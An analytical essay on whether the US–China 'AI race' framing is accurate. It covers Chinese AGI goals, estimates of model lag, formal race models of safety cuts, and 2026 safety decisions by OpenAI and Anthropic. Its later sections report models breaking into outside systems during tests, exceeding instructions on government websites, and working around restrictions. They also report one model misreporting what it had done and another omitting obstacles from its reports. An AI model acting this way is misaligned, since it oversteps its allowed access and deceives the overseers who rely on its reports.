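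Local programs and sympathetic scientists make it likely that a growing number of people in the Chinese state want AGI, but they do not show that Beijing is trying to build it before the United States does. Officials who believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to leave the project to city governments and application contests.

### What Chinese founders want

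The heads of China's AI companies are much less cautious than its officials. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai said his company was researching superintelligence.

Among the large companies, Alibaba has stated the most ambitious goal. In early 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had made superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba sells computing power to other companies, so it benefits when they expect a great deal from AI. But American executives have the same incentive, and it would be inconsistent to treat Altman's statements about AGI as a plan and Wu's as advertising.

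Some in the industry disagree. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's interest in practical problems with an American interest in philosophical ones.

Chinese developers who want AGI often imagine it differently from their American counterparts. Many researchers at leading American companies expect AI that writes software to take over AI research and speed up its own progress. Chinese scientists and executives more often say that a machine needs a body, or at least a detailed model of the physical world, to become generally intelligent. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes giving an AI "brain" hands and feet so that it can act, see what happens and learn from the result. Learning this way would be much slower than improving through software alone.

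A shortage of advanced chips may partly explain the difference, because a theory in which robots and factories matter most is attractive in a country that has plenty of both. However, Chinese developers don't always act according to that theory. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Z.ai and Moonshot are also concentrating on AI that writes software. Qian concludes that Chinese developers are doing much of what Americans would call self-improvement without using that name.

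This is the best evidence for claim 2, because it concerns what developers build rather than what they say. It also shows why the claim is wrong to treat each country as a single competitor. The Chinese government strongly influences how many chips DeepSeek can import and where its researchers can travel, but DeepSeek chose its own goal. Some Chinese companies are pursuing roughly the same goal as OpenAI and Anthropic, with less money and without a national project behind them.

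Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* takes the same view, and its full headline adds "but U.S. companies are". Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the Chinese government's published priorities, but his argument gives too little weight to the Chinese companies, since Liang and Wu set their own goals and described them to Chinese audiences.

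### How far behind are Chinese models?

In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models in general ability, and probably somewhat further behind in hacking. Estimates over the year varied considerably:

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | April 2026 | China's top models | "Several months or more" |
| Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* | 2026 | Frontier models in general | 2–3 months, down from 12–14 |
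| CAISI | 2026 | Hacking by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking by open-weight models | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of open-weight models | About 3 months |

The last two come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to compare Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so Chinese companies lead among models anyone can download.

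A lag in months usually means the time between one model reaching a score and another matching it. Suppose an American model scores 60 on a test in September and a Chinese model first scores 60 in December. The lag is three months, even if American models have reached 75 by then. If progress speeds up, the same three months will correspond to a larger difference in ability.

Much of the gap between Raschka's estimate and Epoch AI's is probably because one measures hacking and the other measures general ability. General scores combine tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Developers know what these tests look like and can prepare their models for them. Breaking into a computer network requires a long series of steps without a serious mistake, and Chan lists long tasks among the areas where American models are clearly ahead.

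Copying may also help Chinese developers more on some tests than on others. American companies accuse several of them of "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chan considers the accusations serious but says that distillation can improve a model only a limited amount and that published Chinese research contains real innovations.

Estimates of the lag also depend on their date, because the lag shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows when an American company does. Raschka's estimate came seven weeks after Epoch AI's, long enough for one release to change the lag. Even for hacking alone, CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates differ by two or three months, so a difference of that size between two estimates doesn't mean much.

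Raschka and Epoch AI leave out models that the public can't download or use. American companies keep some of their strongest models for themselves or for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Some Chinese companies may be holding back their best models too, so the lag between the two countries' best unreleased models could be longer or shorter than any of these figures.

A short lag is also weak evidence that the two sides share a goal. Chinese and American developers want to sell to many of the same programmers and businesses, and those customers look at the same test results, so Alibaba would need a good score whether it wanted superintelligence or just more cloud customers.

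### Could the framing make itself true?

Even if China is not racing to AGI now, American policy that assumes it is could lead it to start. Washington might restrict China's access to chips because it fears a Chinese AGI program. Beijing would then conclude that the United States wanted to hold China back, spend more on AI and work on it more secretly. American officials would see this as proof that they had been right. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a dangerous fiction for this reason. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each side answers the other's measures with stronger ones.

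Something like this has already happened with chips. According to Chan, American controls under Trump and Biden "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades and had set ambitious targets in 2014, but the controls made the goal far more urgent. They also forced Chinese developers who might have stayed with Nvidia to start working with Huawei.

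The framing may also weaken people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its *AI Action Plan*. One Chinese participant said at a meeting there that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is one person's remark, and Chinese leaders have since spoken more openly about losing control of AI. But it matches the debate in Washington, where opponents of regulation point to China.

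The prediction about AGI has not come true so far. After more than two years of chip controls and talk of an American Manhattan Project, China's State Council issued a plan focused on AI adoption. The Five-Year Plan's cautious line on AGI came seven months later, and Qian traces the interest in AGI mainly to Chinese scientists and companies. The controls may even have made the two countries' goals more different, because the chip shortage gave Chinese researchers a reason to prefer robots and efficient models to the huge data centers that American companies consider necessary.

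Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, compares the two countries' pursuit of AI to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go after hares should do the same, so their expectations can decide the outcome. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone while China collects hares, meaning useful AI in factories and hospitals.

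The stag hunt comparison explains why expectations matter, but it doesn't fit superintelligence, because an American company might well build that without Chinese help, while a lone hunter never catches the stag. Safe development is a closer match for the stag, since neither country can guarantee it alone. Each might accept limits if it expected the other to do so, and describing AI development as a race makes that expectation harder to form.

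American developers could also alarm Beijing without anyone mentioning a race. China's minister of state security warned about Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model because of what they could do to Chinese computer systems. If the Chinese government saw such models improving every few months, it might decide to do whatever it took to catch up, however Washington described them. Changing the language would help only if officials also changed what they did about chips, military AI and contacts between the two governments.

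The clearest sign that the prediction was coming true would be Beijing gathering the chips now scattered across many data centers and giving them to one or two developers, with orders to build the most capable model possible. ChinaTalk also names a concentration of resources as a signal to watch for. A project of that size would be hard to hide, because the chips would have to come from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which need them to serve their own customers.

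## When does competition make a developer cut safety?

Competition makes a developer cut safety when a rival is close behind, each badly wants to beat the other, and skipping precautions saves time. A formal model from 2013 shows how these conditions combine. With a small extension, it shows that a domestic company close behind can put more pressure on a developer than a much more hostile foreign one. Claim 3 of the race framing is that the foreign rival is the main pressure on developers to cut safety. Whether that is true therefore depends on how close each rival is.

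### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is:

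- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could represent the profit that the loser misses. Between states, it could be much higher. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

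### How safe can the leader afford to be?

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the second team trails the leader by Δ. To overtake, it must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the rival has two options:

- It can overtake with a safety level just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which gives the rival an expected payoff of s(1 − e).

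Staying behind is at least as good for the rival when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. It therefore takes fewer precautions when its lead is shorter or enmity is greater. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. The leader cuts safety to keep its rival from trying to overtake, so safety falls even if the rival never overtakes.

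Some people use similar reasoning to argue for racing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to "cash in" part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the US government would want to use its lead that way. In the model, the leader always does, because the model includes no other use for the time.

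### Which rival sets the limit?

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same level of enmity and mention letting it differ between teams only as a possible refinement. The example below, which is not in their paper, adds that refinement with invented numbers.

A leading company has one rival at home and one abroad. The home rival trails by 0.05 and has an enmity of 0.2, so it limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The foreign rival trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 1, so its limit is 0.3/1 = 0.3. The leader cannot exceed the lower limit, so the home rival determines the leader's safety level, even though the foreign rival is five times as hostile. If the foreign rival's gap falls to 0.2, its limit also falls to 0.2, and it determines the leader's safety level instead. With these enmities, the foreign rival matters more only when its gap is less than five times the home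 rival's.

Suppose the foreign gap is 0.3 again and the government requires the two home companies to keep a safety level of at least 0.5. The leader can no longer drop to 0.3 to protect its lead. The foreign company can win with any safety level below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and because its enmity is 1, it gets nothing by staying behind. So it overtakes the leader, and the chance of disaster is higher than without the rule.

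| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, foreign gap 0.3 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| No rule, foreign gap 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Floor of 0.5 at home only, foreign gap 0.3 | Foreign company | Just under 0.2 | Just over 80% |
| Floor of 0.3 at home only, foreign gap 0.3 | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Floor of 0.5 for all three, foreign gap 0.3 | Leader | About 0.55 | About 45% |

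Claim 4, that stricter rules at home give the other side the lead, holds in the third row but not in the fourth, where the lower floor stops the two home companies from undercutting each other and still keeps the leader out of the foreign company's reach.

Estimates of China's lag are in months, and nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units or how to measure enmity, so the example can't show which rival matters more to a real developer. It does show that evidence of hostility between two countries is not enough to determine this.

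*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, also finds that both hostility and the distance between them matter. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

People in an experiment also responded more to their rivals than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant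 difference. The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found no significant effects, and the experiment did not test how companies behave.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

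| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

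*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

More surprisingly, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation, while a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to almost nothing. However, when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

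Secrecy looks less attractive in later models. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes an understanding to go slowly harder to keep. This model is a better guide to real developers than a race in which each team chooses once, because developers release new AI models every few months and can react to one another.

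### Is there only one winner?

In the 2013 model, the first team to finish takes everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, questions this assumption. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize. Companies in such a race would still gain from speed, especially if they were close together, but a single delay would harm them less.

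*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for a prize that they are more likely, but not certain, to win if they arrive early. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. Three labs competing for this prize put half of their computing into making AI more capable and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If arriving first mattered half as much, they would put 8 percent of their computing into capability, and the risk would fall to 49 percent.

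Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how much the prize rewards speed so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. These percentages are therefore not forecasts. But the labs race even though the model contains no foreign rival, so commercial competition within one country can be enough to produce the behavior attributed to a foreign rival in claim 3.

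Competition can also delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it for longer. The first to release wins more customers, which may tempt both to release too early. But a release also shows whether the technology is safe, and a rival with similar technology can learn from that without taking the risk itself. If private testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release first. They are more likely to wait when the product has a moderately high chance of being unsafe, and they tend to race when that chance is lower.

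### Does safety always cost speed?

Rendall and colleagues say that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. Testing takes time and staff, and a cautious company may have to delay a release or give up a profitable product. In the 2013 model, every precaution puts a developer at this kind of disadvantage.

Some safety work also makes a product better. A model that reliably follows instructions is less dangerous and easier to sell, so developers have a commercial reason to improve reliability even in a close race. Competition is more likely to make them cut precautions that customers can't see, such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

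Developers can also respond to a safety requirement by speeding up. In Gan's model, labs normally use 5 percent of their computing for safety. If every lab has to use 25 percent, the racing labs take computing away from their customers and raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs also agree on how fast to go, it falls to about 4 percent. Gan applies this result to an accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but did not limit their speed.

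### Does a disaster hit everyone?

A disaster that would harm every team gives even a selfish team a reason to be careful. In the 2013 model, the worse the disaster is, the less a rival's victory matters by comparison. This has the same effect as lower enmity between teams, so the leader can take more precautions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race takes almost everything, the risk of even a huge catastrophe deters nobody from going first. A catastrophe would harm every player equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when they decide whether to go first. The 2013 model is less bleak, largely because a trailing team in it can overtake only by taking more risk than the leader, so staying behind makes a disaster less likely. A company that expects its rival to take the same risk anyway doesn't have that reason to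 hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can respond to each other, their behavior depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, a firm that is ahead pauses to protect its own future profits. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is a reason to doubt that competition always ends in a race to the bottom, although Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know how dangerous their technology is.

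Rendall and colleagues argue that because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI, each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about technology that helps prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Many AI accidents would hurt only one company's customers or reputation. A rival could then benefit if the leading company failed, so it would be less eager to take the same risks to get ahead.

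### How customers, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that unsafe drugs cost their makers more, through lost customers, lawsuits and regulation. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI.

Customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, but few can judge the safety of a complex model. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers, who would suffer many of the worst harms.

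Lawsuits make a company pay for some of those harms. In the three-company example, the home rival would overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.3, because winning with a safety level just under 0.25 is worth more to it than the 0.24 it gets by staying behind. Suppose a home company that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty worth a tenth of the prize. If the rival overtook the leader, it would have a 75 percent chance of paying that penalty, so overtaking would be worth only about 0.175. The rival would stay behind, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.3 without losing to either rival. But the penalty works only if the company can pay it and a court still exists to enforce it.

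Choi and colleagues work out how much liability a company without competitors should face. If it receives a quarter of the benefits of its product as profit, it should pay for a quarter of the expected harm. If it pays for less, it will release too early. Competition can cause companies to release too early even when liability is set correctly, so they think direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act may be necessary.

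Regulation can require a precaution or make skipping it expensive. In 2019, when hardly any rules for AI existed, Askell and colleagues warned that regulators might not understand the technology and that companies could move abroad. Today California's maximum fine is small compared with the profits from leading the market, while the EU's maximum fine rises with the size of the company.

Companies can also agree to be careful together, but each has to trust the others. Askell and colleagues compare a company's expected payoffs from being careful and from cutting corners. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If fines or lawsuits reduce the 4 to 2, being careful becomes the better choice for a company that thinks the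 other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. A law that applies to both companies can therefore make cooperation possible without forcing it.

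## What has moved developers' safety decisions in practice?

The main safety decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed incidents and failed tests at the companies themselves. Two earlier decisions were about competition, but neither company named a foreign rival when it explained them. These cases therefore give little support to Claim 3 of the race framing, that the foreign rival is the main pressure on developers to cut back on safety. Decisions about publishing model weights support it more, since competition from China has clearly influenced at least one American company there.

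### Six decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic

| Date | What changed | Stated reason | Rival named | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model with weaker ones | The other developer would already have raised the risk to everyone | None; any frontier developer | None stated |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | Less careful developers would set the pace | None; competitors in general | Anthropic cited the lack of federal action |
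| July–August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | Safeguards had to catch up with more capable models | None | None stated |
| September 25, 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | It needed additional safeguards | None | OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites were involved |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test | None | None stated |
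| October 2026 | Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Models had taken unintended actions on real websites | None | Government agencies ran some of the websites |

In the first two cases the companies changed what they promised to do in future. In the other four they slowed or restricted their own work, and none of them gave competition as a reason.

### Promises that depend on competitors

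The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust the policy's requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

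The reasoning is sensible up to a point. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second company protects few people by refusing to help. But if companies follow this reasoning, the least careful developer could gradually lower everyone else's standards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main criticisms of the new framework.

OpenAI's clause names no rival, but an open-weight model is most likely to trigger it, because users can remove such a model's safeguards. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is very good at hacking, was close to a test of the clause. When Z.ai published the weights at the end of August 2026, OpenAI was adding safeguards against hacking by its own models, and four weeks later it paused training. The release of a capable Chinese model did not lead OpenAI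 to relax its safeguards, though one case can't show that it will never use the clause.

Anthropic went further and dropped a commitment to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

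The company added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic changed a promise because of what it expected competitors to do, and did not say that a competitor had forced it to weaken anything.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons less related to rivals. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't call the risk low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic had started a long laboratory study, but stronger models were available before such studies finished. Some of the strictest protections against theft were also more than any single company could achieve. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely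 to require help from national security agencies.

The third reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has similarly argued that one laboratory's pause would achieve little unless well-funded laboratories in several countries joined in. On the commentary's reading, both the United States and China would have to take part.

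Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. From the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but Williams and Freund think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to promise less.

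The new policy ties Anthropic's behavior to its position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the race model in the previous section, where the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer. If all competitors can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them, even if that requires delays. Neither commitment distinguishes between American and Chinese competitors, so the closest competitor matters most.

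The law had little to do with either promise, because no American statute requires a developer to pause. But California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI published its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 (OpenAI (2026)), and OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires.

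### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves through trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

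On August 7 OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. This written rule seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision. California's law may have helped a little, since OpenAI risked a small fine for ignoring the rule.

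OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. It extended its existing monitoring to more of its models' training and testing, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covered. But the delay to GPT-6 Astra was short, and OpenAI had launched the model by September 11, within five weeks of the warning. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the training pause would affect later releases.

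On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI paused even though President Trump was pressing against a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and would keep its lead.

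Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during testing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and would concentrate on the safety of later models.

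OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. However, in two tests the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI may have judged this a smaller problem than GPT-6.1's dishonesty, but outsiders can't easily tell how strict its standard was in either case.

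Anthropic also slowed down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, moved staff to security work, and required each team to meet security conditions before returning to its previous job. Anthropic paused this training alone, six months after giving up its promise to do so. Neither company stopped development altogether.

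In October Anthropic found more unintended actions on live websites, during evaluations and ordinary internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) announced that the company was suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, even though it considered the harm minimal. The suspension makes the tests safer but less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how a model behaves on the real internet.

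### Can the stated reasons be trusted?

A company's explanation is evidence of what it wants people to believe, but only sometimes of why it acted. Liu reports that Chinese internet users suspected OpenAI's first pause was fashionable marketing or a cover for a training run that had gone badly. People outside the company can't tell whether an unpublished model is dangerous or disappointing. However, incidents that other organizations confirmed give OpenAI's account some support.

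A shortage of computing capacity may also have motivated OpenAI's pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of chips loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage would have made the decision easier.

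The companies also choose which rivals to mention. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government repeatedly mentioned China. A month later, when the company announced the clause on lowering safeguards, it mentioned only "another frontier AI developer". Mentioning China is useful in a request to Washington, where both parties want to beat it. In a safety policy, naming a Chinese company would give readers a specific claim to check, and naming an American one could start a public quarrel and suggest that the company was following its competitor's lead.

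The lack of any mention of China therefore doesn't prove that executives weren't thinking about it. Internal messages, or board papers that weighed the downsides of a delay against the position of particular competitors, would be much better evidence. Outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic might see such discussions.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025, according to a list kept by the testing organization METR, and none of them was Chinese. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, committed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025, but missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by an industry association. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but did not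 specify a level of danger at which they would stop.

The most detailed Chinese framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. Adopting this method is voluntary for developers.

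DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. R1 did considerably better with DeepSeek's own filtering software around it. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbreak could make the model produce dangerous material, and advised companies running the open weights to add similar filters.

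R1's results suggest that filing shapes only part of safety work in China. The content training and filters that a public chatbot needs take real effort, and some of the results, such as refusals to help with crimes, are useful anywhere. But a developer has to maintain the filters only on its own service, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. The filing tests also do not cover weapons knowledge or loss of control. A developer can therefore satisfy the regulator while doing very little about these dangers, which American frameworks emphasize.

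Chinese developers publish their models' weights mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gave a company only a temporary advantage, and that openness earned respect and attracted talent. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind, but Baidu changed its position because of competition from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Weeks after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, Baidu announced that it would publish the weights of its next main model, and it did so that June.

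Baidu's release of the weights was an important safety decision as well as a commercial one, because Baidu can't recall them. Chinese developers have recently become a little more careful about what they publish. For example, MiniMax released a weakened public version of M4 two months after Beijing proposed limits on exporting AI with hacking abilities, so the proposal may have influenced MiniMax more than any rival did.

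### How do Chinese and American developers compare?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades developers on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight independent experts then gave the grades. In the overall score, a C counts as 2 and a D as 1.

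| Developer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The top three companies scored far above everyone else. All three Chinese companies scored badly, but so did xAI and Meta, which work under the same American laws and compete in the same market as OpenAI. If pressure from a foreign rival mainly determined how careful a company was, the American developers should have scored more alike. Differences in leadership, staff and business model probably matter more.

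No company scored above a D on plans for keeping much more capable AI under control. The grades predate every 2026 decision described here.

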